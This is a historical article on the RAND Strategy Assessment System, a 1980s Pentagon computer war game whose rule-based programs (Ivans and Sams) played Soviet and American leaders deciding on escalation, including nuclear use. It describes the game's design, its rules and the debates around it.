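# The RAND Strategy Assessment System and its automated leaders, Ivan and Sam

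## Why the Pentagon wanted computers to play both sides, 1978 to 1983

The RAND Strategy Assessment System was a computer war game about conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union, including nuclear war. The RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, built it in the 1980s for the US Department of Defense. People could play it, but its designers meant it to run mostly without them. Programs made decisions for the Soviet and American leaders, their theatre commanders and the other countries in the game. RAND's staff wrote several versions of each leadership and nicknamed the Soviet ones Ivans and the American ones Sams.

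The research programme behind the game was called the Rand Strategy Assessment Center, or RSAC. RAND originally named it the "Strategic" Assessment Center, but changed the word so that nobody would take it to mean nuclear forces alone. The software had no separate name at first, and Shukiar still called it "the RSAC system" in *Automated War Gaming* in May 1985. The name RAND Strategy Assessment System, or RSAS, came into use for the software sometime after that. The Center kept its own name, under which RAND published Davis's *Applying artificial intelligence techniques to strategic-level gaming and simulation* (1988).

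### War games, combat models and expert systems

In a traditional political-military war game, a Red team plays the Soviet Union, a Blue team plays the United States, and a Control team plays everyone else. Control also tells Red and Blue how their battles went, rules on whether moves are possible, and introduces bad luck, such as the sudden loss of a satellite or an aircraft carrier. In *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center*, Davis and Winnefeld (1983) valued such games for what they taught about allies, supply problems and the two sides' different aims. They cited Admiral Chester Nimitz, who said the kamikaze attacks were the only major events of the Pacific war that had surprised him, because officers had played out the rest at Newport beforehand.

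An analytic combat model is a set of equations that calculates losses, ground gained or targets destroyed from the forces on each side. A typical calculation gives the chance that one warhead from a Soviet SS-19 missile destroys the silo of an American Minuteman. The same inputs always give the same answer, so the analyst can change one number and see what difference it makes. But the model doesn't simulate anyone making decisions, and modellers tended to leave out whatever they could not measure, such as leadership, morale and surprise. As Shukiar put it, analysts could ask "what if" about a parameter but not about behaviour. The Pentagon still relied heavily on this kind of work. It estimated that its quantitative studies cost about a quarter of a billion dollars a year, according to *Models, Data, And War*, a critique by GAO, Congress's auditors.

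RAND joined the two methods by using expert systems, a technique from artificial intelligence. An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as a long list of if-then rules, each giving the action to take under a certain condition. By the early 1980s researchers had built such systems for medical diagnosis and geological surveying. Davis and Winnefeld liked them because a user who thought a decision odd could trace the rule that had produced it, then either change the rule or revise his own view. Where experts disagreed about the Soviet Union, analysts could keep both sets of rules and run the game with each.

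### From the Defense Science Board to RAND

The programme's sponsor in the Pentagon was the Office of Net Assessment, a small staff that compares American military strength with that of rivals over the long run. Andrew Marshall directed the office from 1973 to 2015.

In 1978 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, met at Woods Hole and discussed what was wrong with American analysis of nuclear strategy. Fritz Ermarth, one of the participants, published an article that year about the gap between American and Soviet thinking, drawing on work at RAND. He argued that the aim of American doctrine was to deter war by threatening catastrophic damage, while the aim of Soviet doctrine was to survive a nuclear war and in some meaningful way win it. If he was right, calculating how many targets American missiles could destroy revealed little about what would deter Moscow, because deterrence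 depended on the Soviets' own assessment.

The Board recommended research into new methods, and Marshall took the lead. On 7 November 1979 the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon body that studied the effects of nuclear weapons, issued a statement of what the government wanted. The agency complained that existing methods made it hard to study escalation or to follow a war from start to finish. It expected the solution to be a style of war gaming that combined human judgement with computer models and bookkeeping. It did not want just a bigger computer model, or a gaming facility whose results depended on decisions that nobody could repeat.

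The agency did not ask for automatic players in that statement. RAND proposed them, and Davis and Winnefeld admit that the idea was "initially quite controversial". Work began in April 1980 with a nine-month demonstration. For it, according to *New Methods for Strategic Analysis* (Levin and Builder, 1982), the team automated everything from the force calculations to the players. RAND showed the result in January 1981 and began a second phase late that year. The Defense Nuclear Agency held the contract and received the reports. *Improving the Military Content of Strategy Analysis Using Automated War Games* (Davis and Williams, 1982) describes the programme as supported by the Director of Net Assessment and "facilitated" by the agency.

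### The case against human teams

Human games were slow, covered a single scenario, and left records too thin for anyone to reconstruct why a team had acted as it did. Some of this was curable. Players could write down their reasoning, and a director could replay a game with one close decision reversed. Davis and Winnefeld considered that route and gave four objections to it: the time such games take, the boredom of players after a few repetitions, their dislike of working under many constraints, and the cost of keeping enough experts on hand. (Their list does not include the explanation that later became popular, that human players would not use nuclear weapons.)

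Shukiar adds that a team that has already played a game knows how it came out, a problem more money would not have solved. That knowledge affects the team's answer when somebody asks what it would have done if the crisis had begun differently. A program can start again from the same point with no memory of the earlier run. Levin and Builder valued machine players mainly because the reasons for their moves were explicit, so other people could dispute them.

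Automated games still needed specialists on the Soviet Union, but the specialists now wrote rules instead of playing in the games. Davis and Winnefeld found it hard to get political scientists to spell out what they believed about a country, and this limited their work as much as any problem with the computers.

### Four agents and a library of plans

RAND divided the game among four main programs, which it called agents. The Red Agent and the Blue Agent made the decisions of the Soviet Union and the United States. The Green Agent, known in these years as Scenario Agent, covered all other countries and determined whether an ally lent its bases, asked for help or joined the fighting. An analyst set each country's temperament beforehand, for instance as a reluctant ally. The Force Agent tracked military forces worldwide and calculated the results of combat. In the early versions, the agents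 took turns in a fixed order, for perhaps 10 to 30 superpower moves. A housekeeping program set the time between moves in those versions, but by 1985 the Force Agent controlled the timing.

Most military studies of the time started from a scenario supplied by somebody else, but the RAND Strategy Assessment System generated the scenario as its output. An analyst who wanted to see a particular war had to find assumptions that would lead to it, so people at RAND sometimes called the system an "assumptions trap".

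The Red and Blue Agents choose their strategies from a library of analytic war plans rather than inventing them. Military specialists write these plans in advance, after working through a possible campaign with maps, intelligence and manual games. Each plan covers a war from beginning to end and branches wherever the enemy's behaviour or the outcome of a battle could change the war's course. Davis and Winnefeld illustrate the idea with a world of three countries. Red may invade country X by a fast plan or a slow one, and Blue may respond with conventional forces. One side wins decisively. If the loser then escalates to full-scale nuclear war, the winner retaliates in kind. Each path through these choices is a possible scenario, and the agents' rules and the available forces determine which path a game follows.

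Real plans have far too many branches to draw, so RAND's staff wrote them as rules, and the later design left blanks for details such as the number of divisions. Each agent could read the other side's library of plans but not its choices, so it could work through likely replies as a chess program does. But a game could include only strategies that a specialist had thought of.

### The chain of command

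Both superpower agents are hierarchies. In the prototype that Shukiar describes, the National Command Level represents the president and the National Security Council, or their Soviet equivalents, and selects the war plan. The Global Command Level does the work of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department, assigning forces to theatres and handling messages to other countries. A supertheatre command coordinates neighbouring theatres, as NATO's supreme commander does in Europe. Each area command under it runs a single theatre, such as Central Europe.

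Most of these programs are idle at any given moment. At every tick of the clock, the system tests two kinds of condition. A wake-up rule fires when an event the plan provides for occurs, such as the end of a deployment, and the theatre program moves to its next step. A bound breaks when events contradict the plan's premises, for example when the enemy uses nuclear weapons in a theatre where the current plan is for conventional war. The theatre program then reports the broken bound to the level above, which can adjust the plan, replace it or refer the matter higher. The clock stops until the programs have finished.

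RAND's programmers created an English-like language, Rand-Abel (at first called ABEL), so that military specialists could read and change such rules themselves. One line in a theatre plan reads, "If reason-for-move is bound-broken Then perform Notify-higher-authority".

People could step in almost anywhere. An observer could stop the game, inspect the state of the world, change a figure or rewrite a rule. A human team could replace the national leaders, though it had to pick from the same library of plans. The team was also supposed to leave the Force Agent alone, since a direct order to fire tactical nuclear weapons would invalidate a conventional war plan. How best to divide the work between people and machines remained unsettled. Bennett and Davis (1984), in *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis*, listed this among the challenging issues the prototype had raised.

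### Mark I, Mark II and Mark III

RAND reached this design in stages. The Mark I system of January 1981 was a proof of principle with little military content. It had an automatic Red, which worked by matching patterns, but no automatic Blue. *The Mark II Red and Blue Agent Control Systems* (Jones, LaCasse and LaCasse, 1983) explains the procedure. An operator described the crisis by choosing values for 15 descriptors. The program compared this with several hundred stored situations, each with its own instructions for action, and displayed the four closest. The operator normally carried out the best match's instructions. If they made no sense, the staff wrote new ones on the spot and added them to the store.

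Mark II, which RAND used for experiments in 1982, had both a Red and a Blue Agent. They ran the same code, about 4,800 lines, and differed only in their data. The description of the world had grown to 780 items, covering each country's alignment, the situation at sea, the fighting in each theatre, the weapons in use and the alert status of long-range nuclear forces. After finding the closest match, the program applied conditional instructions, some of which required it to project what would happen next. Mark II still needed four or five operators and a supervising analyst, and one cycle of moves took up to 20 minutes.

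The experiments began with a Soviet invasion of Iran. Davis and Winnefeld describe a baseline game and four variants, in which the analysts changed the American force posture, the Blue Agent's behaviour or the behaviour of other countries. In one run, Red called off the invasion because American forces arrived so quickly. Others ended with Iran partitioned, and one led to central nuclear war. Davis and Winnefeld acknowledge that the assumptions about forces and behaviour were crude, so the runs are not evidence about Iran. They did show that the system could simulate a war from a regional invasion to a nuclear exchange, and that changing one input could change the outcome.

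In *Design for an Advanced Red Agent for the Rand Strategy Assessment Center*, Steeb and Gillogly (1983) proposed that Mark III stop matching whole situations. Its Red Agent would instead follow a branching script, test its next actions in a simulation, and look for changes if the projected result fell short of its goal. In their example, Red considers a worldwide strike on American military targets to limit retaliation. Its model of Blue predicts that the Americans would launch their missiles during the attack, so Red revises the plan to also blind the American early-warning systems. The design had three levels of command, and the chain had grown longer by 1985.

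### What RAND concluded in 1983

Davis and Winnefeld judged the approach feasible and urged the Pentagon to commit to several more years of development, leading to a government centre with a staff of 35 to 50. Their own organisation, RAND, would do much of the work. They considered the system good for drawing out assumptions, checking a strategy for gaps and showing how changes in inputs affected a result. They acknowledged that it could not prove one strategy better than another or predict the course of events, and they thought it unsuited to peacetime crises, where short-term politics often drives decisions.

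In 1979 the Defense Nuclear Agency asked for predictive validity at least equal to that of existing strategic models. Davis and Winnefeld offered less. They discussed a chart of how often different wars might break out across many runs, but wrote that there was no reason to expect such a result to be accurate and that data to test it would probably never exist.

Another difficulty was the number of games a study required. A bare-minimum study, with two versions each of Ivan and Sam and a few values for every other variable, required 5,760 games, and the variations analysts would prefer required about 410 million. They hoped to run two to four games a day, so even the smaller study would take four to eight years. They expected shortcuts to cut the total by a factor of three, and random sampling to cut it further where all cases deserved equal weight.

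They also worried about the people who would use the system. An official who saw only the few runs that suited his views could mistake them for findings. Without professional standards for the work, they expected a flood of self-serving studies that would discredit the method.

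## Writing a Soviet and an American leader: Ivan K and Sam 5

To write rules for a national leader, RAND's staff first needed a way to describe the situations he might face and some idea of what kind of leader he was. They began with the situations. *Concepts and Models of Escalation* (Davis and Stan, 1984) reviewed American, West European and Soviet writing on how wars escalate and proposed a framework for turning it into rules.

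### Signalling and warfighting

Western theorists used "escalation" in two senses. One was a deliberate move, in which one side raises the level of violence to make the other reconsider. Davis and Stan connected this sense with the economist Thomas Schelling, who called forcing an opponent to change course "compellence". The other was a process that nobody chose, in which both sides find themselves fighting an ever larger war.

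Davis and Stan took the idea of sorting conflicts by severity from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, whose 1965 escalation ladder had 44 rungs, from "ostensible crisis" to "spasm or insensate war". They thought the ladder too Western for a game with a Soviet player. Kahn had admitted to giving the Soviets a kind of military behaviour that might fit only Americans. The ladder encouraged people to imagine leaders moving up or down one rung at a time and stopping wherever they liked, which suits a theory of bargaining, and it treated the fighting in Europe as little more than a trigger. A single ladder also could not describe a war fought at different levels in different places, and it did not distinguish a conventional war that had never gone nuclear from one that had gone nuclear and then returned to conventional fighting.

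They replaced the ladder with a grid, with theatres across the top and levels of conflict down the side. One of their examples has tactical nuclear weapons in use in Southwest Asia, in Europe and at sea, chemical weapons in Southwest Asia, and conventional fighting in space, all at the same time.

Davis and Stan also separated two purposes for which a leader might escalate. NATO planned its first use of nuclear weapons as a political signal. It would fire a small number, between one and 60 in Davis and Stan's definition of demonstrative use, to persuade Moscow that continuing was too dangerous. Soviet military writers focused on winning. They stressed surprise, initiative and the destruction of enemy forces, and they considered restraint foolhardy. By that logic, a demonstration gives away the initiative and the war escalates anyway. The two kinds of leader therefore need different rules,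 because one has to judge how large a strike would make the enemy stop and the other how much faster a strike would let his armies advance.

Davis and Stan wanted to model leaders who could bargain in some circumstances and fight to win in others, instead of simply making every Sam a signaller and every Ivan a warfighter. Soviet doctrine described an ideal war, with a clear enemy and few political constraints, and they expected Soviet leaders to behave less predictably in a murkier one. They pointed to a large Soviet exercise in 1981 that did not simulate nuclear war. Their evidence was indirect, drawn from published writings, force structure and patterns of training, and they warned that some of it might have been prepared with American intelligence in mind.

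### Seventeen situations, starting in Iran

Davis, Bankes and Kahan (1986), in *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games*, set out six steps for modeling a leader before writing any code. An analyst limits the range of scenarios, writes an essay about the leader, fills in a checklist of his temperament, draws decision trees of his grand strategy, completes a matrix of likely escalations, and writes down his guiding principles. The paper works through the steps for one Soviet leader, Ivan K, and one American, Sam 5, neither of whom was a best estimate of how a real government would behave.

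To limit the scenarios, they assumed that war begins with a Soviet invasion of Southwest Asia. It may spread to the oceans and to Europe, and a European war may become nuclear. Nobody uses nuclear weapons in Southwest Asia unless somebody has used them in Europe, and nothing dramatic happens in China or Africa. Within these limits they went back to a ladder as a convenient shorthand, since writing rules for every combination on the grid would have been unmanageable. It had 17 situations:

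| Rungs | Situation |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Soviet preparations to invade Iran; termination of the war |
| 3–5 | Soviet invasion of Iran; the invasion plus pressure in Europe, such as a blockade of Berlin; conventional war between Soviet and American forces in Southwest Asia |
| 6–7 | Demonstrative conventional action in Europe; general conventional war in Europe |
| 8–9 | Conventional war in Europe after nuclear use there; the same after an intercontinental nuclear exchange |
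| 10–12 | Tactical nuclear war in Europe: demonstrative; general; general after an intercontinental phase |
| 13–15 | Strategic nuclear war in Europe: demonstrative; against military forces; general |
| 16–17 | Intercontinental nuclear war: against military forces; general |

A war counted as conventional again after 24 hours without nuclear use, which dealt with one of the complaints about Kahn. But Davis and colleagues conceded in a footnote that the order of the rungs was somewhat arbitrary, and that the ladder was poorly suited to a conventional war in Europe accompanied by nuclear war at sea or extensive attacks on satellites. It was also a poor fit for a Middle Eastern war in which each superpower backed a local faction and thought the other was the aggressor.

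The designers acknowledged that Soviet writers described similar wars, except that the United States started them. In what Davis and Stan called the standard Soviet scenario, NATO attacks with conventional forces and then tries to use nuclear weapons first. They expected Soviet leaders to follow doctrine most closely in such a war, when the West had invaded and the stakes were clear. The ladder started every war with a Soviet invasion, so it left out the case for which Soviet doctrine was the best guide.

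Fixing an opening move had a practical purpose. Davis and Stan remarked that players who take a war game seriously are very hard to bring to war, or to escalation once at war. They expected plausible rules to make the automated leaders similarly reluctant, so most games between them would end early without a strong initiating event, unless somebody wrote an Ivan bent on world domination at any cost.

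### Two essays

The next step was to write a short essay on how the leader would behave and why, so that a rule-writer could extend it to cases the essay didn't mention. The essays describe each leadership as if it were one man.

Davis and Stan had already sketched Ivan K in 1984 (the K stands for "complex"). The fuller 1986 essay describes him as somewhat aggressive, willing to take risks and contemptuous of the United States, though he suspects that the Americans would become irrational if provoked. He looks for chances to expand. If he gains Iran, he will want more of the Persian Gulf, but he might settle temporarily for northern Iran if the Americans leave the region. He does not intend to start a war in Europe, but if he ends up in one, he will try to keep it short, limited and decisive.

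Ivan K is strongly averse to nuclear war. He thinks any war with the West might well become nuclear, and that the Soviet Union could survive such a war and in some sense prevail. If he came to believe the West was trying to break up the Soviet empire, he might set out to destroy the United States as a world power, even if that meant general nuclear war.

Sam 5 represents one version of flexible response, NATO's policy of answering an attack at whatever level seemed appropriate and escalating deliberately if that failed. He sees nuclear weapons as a way to prevent war. If deterrence fails, he will use a few of them to show resolve and restore it. If the exchange then grows into general tactical nuclear war, he considers his strategy a failure. He will defend Iran strongly, but without nuclear weapons, if his allies join him. In Europe he will respond promptly even to a blockade of Berlin,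 with tactical nuclear weapons if necessary. He will use intercontinental weapons only as a last resort, whereas other Sams would launch them if NATO's defences were about to collapse and tactical weapons had not stopped the Soviet advance.

### The temperament checklist

Davis and colleagues noticed that they had written almost nothing in their essays about Ivan K's attitude to war at sea. A formal checklist was meant to reveal such omissions. *Characterizing the Temperaments of Red and Blue Agents* (Kahan, Schwabe and Davis, 1985) contains an earlier version with 22 attributes. The 1986 version has 20. Two describe how readily the leader changes his goals and his opinion of others. Four are political: his policy on nuclear weapons, his commitment to defend other countries, his appetite for expansion, and his willingness to act without allies. Four describe his style of fighting, including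 how much risk he accepts and how far ahead he looks. The other ten record his beliefs, which can be wrong, about his opponent and both sides' allies.

For each attribute, the analyst picks from a fixed set of values. In the 1985 version, nuclear policy runs from "never-use" to "general-use", which treats nuclear weapons like any others. The values in between are two kinds of no-first-use policy; a pre-emptive policy of striking first only when the enemy seems about to; and an incremental policy, which Kahan and colleagues considered central to flexible response. They warned that if one side holds a pre-emptive or incremental policy and wrongly believes that the other does too, the mistake alone can lead to nuclear war.

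Commitment takes more work to fill in. The analyst sorts the world into concentric shells, starting with the homeland and moving outward through vital, intrinsic, indirect and diffuse interests. For the United States in 1985, Kahan and colleagues put West Germany and Japan among the vital interests, Saudi Arabia among the intrinsic ones and, arguably, Iran among the indirect ones. The analyst then assigns each shell a level of defence, from none through conventional forces to nuclear weapons.

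Two entries on the list can contradict each other. Suppose an enemy is overrunning a region that a leader has committed to defend, with nuclear weapons if necessary, but his policy forbids using them first. To settle such cases, each political and fighting-style attribute has a priority rating. If the commitment is rated higher, the model goes on to test a war plan that includes nuclear weapons. If the nuclear policy is rated higher, the model first pursues every feasible conventional plan. Kahan and colleagues therefore concluded that even a "never-use" leader could resort to nuclear weapons under enough pressure, unless that entry had the highest rating.

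In 1986 the programs did not yet read the checklist ratings. Davis and colleagues described the checklist as an aid to writing and discussing rules, and hoped to build it into the software later. Kahan and colleagues proposed checking a completed list by giving it to a specialist, asking for a description of the government it implied, and comparing that description with the original essay. They had based the first Ivans and Sams on experts' published writings, and planned to consult the experts themselves only once the checklist was part of the system.

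### Where the two strategies collide

The last three steps moved from a leader's character towards his actions. The decision trees show what he expects to happen and which surprises he has prepared for. In Southwest Asia, the trees for Ivan K and Sam 5 both include an American tripwire force in Iran. Sam 5 sends this force mainly to make the Soviets stop rather than fight Americans. In response, Ivan K may negotiate an American withdrawal or attack the force with conventional or chemical weapons.

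In Europe, Ivan K plans a quick conventional invasion of West Germany and Denmark, and hopes that NATO will not hold together. If NATO does hold together and prepares to use nuclear weapons, he must choose whether to pre-empt, reply in kind or, if victory is near, not reply at all. If Sam 5's conventional defence is failing, he makes a demonstrative nuclear strike on one of the Soviet Union's East European allies. If the Soviets keep attacking, he makes a larger strike that includes targets in the Soviet Union. This second strike contradicts his essay, which rules out attacks on the Soviet homeland unless he has warning of an intercontinental attack or the Soviets have made strategic nuclear strikes in Europe. The designers left each analyst to make the steps as consistent with one another as patience allowed.

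To build the escalation matrix, the analyst lists the 17 situations down the side as starting points and across the top as results. A plus sign marks an escalation the leader might well choose, a minus sign marks a step down, and a zero marks no change. Most of the 289 cells stay blank, and the rule-writer can leave those cases until later. Ivan K's matrix has several plus signs in most of the rows for nuclear war in Europe, while Sam 5's has few or none there.

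The guiding principles come closest to rules. Sam 5 escalates in increments, tries to bargain only from strength, avoids risks unless the stakes are high, and shares responsibility with his allies. Ivan K will end a war once he has met his firm objectives and the Americans pose no serious threat. He will also end it if fighting on would surely bring defeat or horrific casualties and stopping would not sacrifice the homeland. He will escalate to pre-empt an attack, or even a probable attack if going second would leave him much worse off. He will also escalate to get out of any level of war he considers unstable or foolish. Davis and colleagues give the example of the demonstrative use of tactical nuclear weapons, so a strike that Sam 5 intends as a signal to stop would give Ivan K a reason to escalate.

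Davis and Stan's 1984 sketch of Ivan K includes an example, worked by hand before anyone had written the rules, that shows how much his choice could depend on circumstances. Soviet and American troops are fighting in Southwest Asia, NATO is mobilising, and anti-Soviet uprisings have broken out in East Germany. Ivan K had put the odds of American intervention at one in three, so the war has not surprised him, and the threat to Eastern Europe makes him judge his options by their military effect. He expects most of NATO to stay out and orders a conventional invasion of West Germany. If a projection shows the attack failing, he may authorise tactical nuclear weapons from the outset, and if that fails as well, he turns to bargaining. If Eastern Europe had been quiet and the American intervention had surprised him, he might have sought a ceasefire instead.

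### What the designers assumed

Every Sam was a status-quo power. Davis and colleagues wrote that this "need not be so in principle", but they gave expansionism real weight only for Ivans. This was partly because Kahan and colleagues defined expansion narrowly. They did not count economic domination unless military force stood behind it, and they put attempts to break up the enemy's empire under a separate attribute, containment, where an American policy of liberating Eastern Europe would have counted as "disrupting". The 1986 checklist dropped containment, which had been the obvious place to describe a Sam who wanted to roll back Soviet power. Yet in Ivan K's essay, he might escalate even to general nuclear war if the West tried to dissolve the Soviet empire. An Ivan could still believe that Sam was expansionist, but he would always be wrong because every Sam in the game defended the status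 quo.

The models also left out domestic politics. Davis and colleagues accepted that it could dominate leaders' decisions in ordinary crises and wars, but they assumed that leaders would attend more to military and strategic considerations in a confrontation that might go nuclear. They offered this as a hypothesis for analysis, and it suited their task of comparing forces and strategies in peacetime. It is weaker as a claim about how a president or a Politburo would behave, since no superpower war had tested it.

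Finally, the designers treated each government as a single actor. They argued that a model could show the effects of internal quarrels, such as delay or poorly coordinated action, without representing the factions. But according to a footnote to Ivan K's essay, his generals might want either to occupy the whole Persian Gulf region or to stay out of it, whereas he prefers to go step by step. The outcome of that argument could determine the course of the war, and the model fixes that outcome in advance. Davis and Stan saw a related problem in decisions that might depend on one man's weariness or on which adviser spoke last, and they proposed expressing a few critical rules as probabilities. With three such decisions on each side and two possible outcomes for each, it would take 64 games to cover every combination.

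### The dispute over Ivan K

One reviewer of the 1986 report called Ivan K "mealy-mouthed" and middle-of-the-road. The reviewer wrote that Ivan K might satisfy a simulation's needs and a group's desire for consensus, but resembled none of the real Ivans Americans would meet in a crisis. Other reviewers found him very realistic. Davis and colleagues printed the criticism in a footnote and replied that the disagreement showed why they needed several models. An ordinary expert system copies people who have proved their skill on many real cases. There had been very few superpower crises and no superpower wars, so the field had "no experts", only specialists with varied opinions.

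That is a good reason not to rely on any one Ivan, but it only partly answers the reviewer, who also objected to how groups arrive at their models. A committee that prefers moderate characters can write several Ivans and make them all moderate. Davis and Stan had planned only three Ivans and two Sams, because they thought a complex leader who acts differently in different circumstances could stand in for many simple ones. Such a small group would include someone like the reviewer's "real Ivans" only if somebody was willing to write one.

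## How the program decided whether to escalate

By 1986 RAND had a working prototype of the National Command Level (NCL) model, the program that made a superpower's top-level decisions. Every Ivan and Sam went through the same steps, but with different rules at each. Once activated, the model assessed the war, revised its assumptions about the opponent and projected events forward. It then decided how far to escalate, what to aim for and which strategy to follow, set limits on its commanders, and tested the resulting plan in a simulation before carrying it out. Davis and colleagues printed sample rules for several of these steps, enough to trace most of a decision.

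### From front lines to "status"

The model usually woke when a bound in its current plan was broken, but success could also wake it. Shukiar describes a leader who wakes because his plan is working far faster than he expected. That leader may then spread the war to new regions and lower his opinion of his enemy.

The designers wanted the model's decisions to rest on the few broad judgements a president might be left with after hours of briefings. Status is how the war is going now, and prospects are how it will probably go under the current plan. Risks cover the chance that events will turn out very differently, for instance because the enemy escalates, and how serious that would be. Warning, meaning signs that the enemy is about to act, is part of status, but some rules also use it directly.

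The program built these judgements in steps, starting with figures taken directly from the simulation. It used the position of the front lines and the losses to determine ground status. It used ground status and the state of the nuclear forces to determine main-theatre status, which it then combined with events elsewhere, new opportunities and warning. Each step depended more than the last on the values and beliefs assigned to the leader. Two versions of Ivan could therefore differ on whether they were winning, even when the front line was the same.

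The program counted events outside the main theatre as bad only if they were worse than the leader would have expected. In a war with the Americans in Southwest Asia, Ivan K rated a conventional war at sea as "marginal", provided it left missile submarines alone, and any nuclear use at sea as "bad".

Davis and colleagues decided against adding up weighted scores, the usual method in quantitative studies, because they thought leaders' trade-offs depended on context. For example, a report that the enemy was about to collapse might outweigh a slow advance. They also did not take thresholds straight from doctrine. Soviet doctrine called for advances of tens of kilometres a day, but they did not believe that Soviet leaders would escalate merely because their armies advanced more slowly.

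### Writing the rules in Rand-Abel

One of the simplest rules reads, "If NATO-is-mobilizing Then Let Strategic-warning be Eur-gen-conv". An Ivan with this rule treats NATO's mobilisation as warning of a general conventional war in Europe. The model could represent warning only through such rules, so it needed a great many of them. Each prototype contained about 4,000 lines of Rand-Abel.

RAND created Rand-Abel partly for speed. *The RAND-ABEL Programming Language* (Shapiro, Hall and colleagues, 1985) reports that the main routine for third countries took ten minutes in ROSIE, RAND's earlier artificial-intelligence language, and less than half a second in the first version of Rand-Abel, even on a slower computer. By 1986 a single rule took under a millisecond. The designers wanted answers within seconds so that an analyst could change a rule and see the result without losing his train of thought.

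Davis and colleagues also wanted people to be able to read the code. Someone who uses a physics simulation can rely on Newton's laws without checking how the program applies them. The NCL models rested only on their authors' judgements, and Davis and colleagues saw no way, even in principle, to validate the models' predictions. Neither they nor their sponsors wanted a black box making arbitrary decisions about nuclear war. In *Rand's Experience in Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Military-Political War Gaming*, Davis (1984) called RAND's pattern-matching Red Agent of 1981 "essentially a black box". The new models kept an explanation log, which recorded the path through the rules that led to each decision.

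Readable sentences turned out not to be enough. When the programme's director reviewed long runs of if-then statements, he could follow each one but not the whole, and he found that important cases were missing. The programmers had also noticed an analyst working out his rules as tables and then laboriously translating them into code. They made tables part of the language, so that the computer could read down the lines until it found one that fitted. An abridged example for Sam 5, fighting a conventional war in Europe, has these lines:

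| Main theatre | Elsewhere | Prospects | Risks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals met | Good | – | – | End the war |
| Progress | Good | Good | Low | Continue the conventional war |
| No progress | Bad | Bad | – | Demonstrative nuclear use |

A dash means that the column makes no difference. In the last line Sam 5 turns to nuclear weapons whether the risks are high or low.

Military officers sometimes stopped a demonstration to read the rules and suggest changes. But Shapiro and colleagues had hoped the code would be completely self-explanatory, and they conceded that parts of it still looked too much like an ordinary computer program. RAND later published Davis's *An Analyst's Primer for the RAND/ABEL Programming Language* (1990), a textbook with exercises for analysts with modest programming skills.

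### The same advance, judged twice

Ivan K's rules for general tactical nuclear war in Europe determine main-theatre status from both the Soviet armies' ground status and the ratio of the two sides' nuclear forces in Europe, where a higher number favours the Soviet side. The result can therefore change even if the armies' positions do not. When they have advanced far enough for their ground status to be "progress", main-theatre status is "progress" at a ratio of 1.6, "no progress" at 1.2, "losses" at 0.9 and "serious losses" at 0.6.

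The program always used the worse of the two measures. A ratio of 3 would not raise this advance to "goals met", and armies that had reached all their objectives would still score only "progress" with a ratio of 1.6. An American strike that destroyed enough Soviet nuclear weapons could therefore make Ivan K rate a ground war as being lost, even if the front line had not moved.

This made some sense, because a side that has lost its nuclear forces in a theatre may be unable to respond if the other escalates. Still, Davis and colleagues called the ratio a simplification. They thought more realistic rules would be based on what each side could still achieve with nuclear strikes.

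Another rule for the same situation sets the risks. It rates them as high if Ivan K has warning of escalation and the ratio of intercontinental weapons would be much worse after striking second in an intercontinental exchange than after striking first, with 50 percent as the threshold. A high rating for "disarming capability" can substitute for the worse ratio. The calculation uses Ivan K's own assumptions about the missiles, so an error about their accuracy could produce a high risk rating when there was little danger.

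### Six pictures of the American leader

After assessing the war, the model reconsidered its opponent. The Soviet model did not have access to Sam's rules. It used a simpler program called Red's Blue, its own picture of the American leadership, and Davis and colleagues sketched six versions:

| Version | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|
| Blue 1 | Slow and indecisive; will not escalate further and may back down or even surrender to avoid a large war |
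| Blue 2 | Escalates step by step as far as demonstrative nuclear use in Europe, but no further |
| Blue 3 | Like Blue 2, but follows NATO's declared policy to the end, including an all-out nuclear attack on the Soviet Union |
| Blue 4 | Acts faster and with less regard for allies; may launch much of that attack without full NATO approval |
| Blue 5 | Acts alone and decisively, including nuclear strikes on military forces in Europe, but avoids endangering the American homeland |
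| Blue 6 | The worst case; fights nuclear wars to avoid losing and may strike first at almost any level |

A short decision table determined which model of Blue Ivan used. Suppose Ivan K invades Iran assuming Blue 1, and later finds himself in a conventional war in Europe. If he has warning of nuclear use there, he replaces Blue 1 with Blue 3. If he has warning of anything worse, he switches to Blue 6, regardless of his previous assumption. If the European war has lasted more than ten days without any warning, he returns to Blue 1. Otherwise he keeps his current assumption.

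Blue 2 is the version closest to Sam 5, but no line in the table leads from Blue 1 to Blue 2. If Ivan K saw Sam 5 preparing a limited nuclear strike, he would wrongly conclude that Sam 5 was prepared to go on to all-out nuclear war. That mistake could bring on a larger war, because his principles let him pre-empt a probable attack when striking second would mean heavy losses. After ten quiet days, he would make the opposite mistake and conclude that Sam 5 was likely to back down, which might encourage Ivan K to press on.

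The table was an illustration, and the designers pointed out that analysts could write far more complex ones. Shukiar recognised the danger that a model might overreact and choose a more extreme opponent than the real one. Much depended on how the model recognised warning. One Ivan might treat an American alert as a precaution, and another as preparation for an attack.

This was the only kind of learning the prototypes had. A model could switch between prewritten pictures, but it could not build a new one from its observations. Davis and colleagues also wanted the models to revise their beliefs about combat, and gave an example of how that could go wrong. Suppose Ivan predicts its armies' speed from the ratio of forces, and they do not move for several days. Ivan might conclude that their maximum speed is zero, when the defenders just have enough troops to hold a continuous line.

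### Testing a plan inside the game

The model projected the course of the war by running a game within the game, which RAND called a look-ahead. The computer saved the current state of the world, then played the war forward using Red's Blue, the Soviet model's version of the American side, in place of the real American model. It recorded the results and returned to the saved state. The first look-ahead was meant to show what would happen after three and 14 days if the leader kept to his current plan. The programmers had to switch off the plan's bounds for this run, because otherwise the bound that had activated the model would have been broken again immediately.

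The prototypes made little use of this first projection because RAND had written them before the whole system worked properly. Davis and colleagues thought simple rules could often replace it. For example, a commander outnumbered five to one can tell he is in trouble without a simulation. They admitted that such a rule could overlook reinforcements about to cut the ratio to two to one.

Look-aheads could also go on forever. If Red's look-ahead simulated Blue, and that simulated Blue ran its own look-ahead, it would need a model of Red, and so on. The designers prevented this by not letting the simulated Blue look ahead. They also gave it full knowledge of events so far, including the war plan Red had been following, unless an analyst wrote in an exception for something like a deception.

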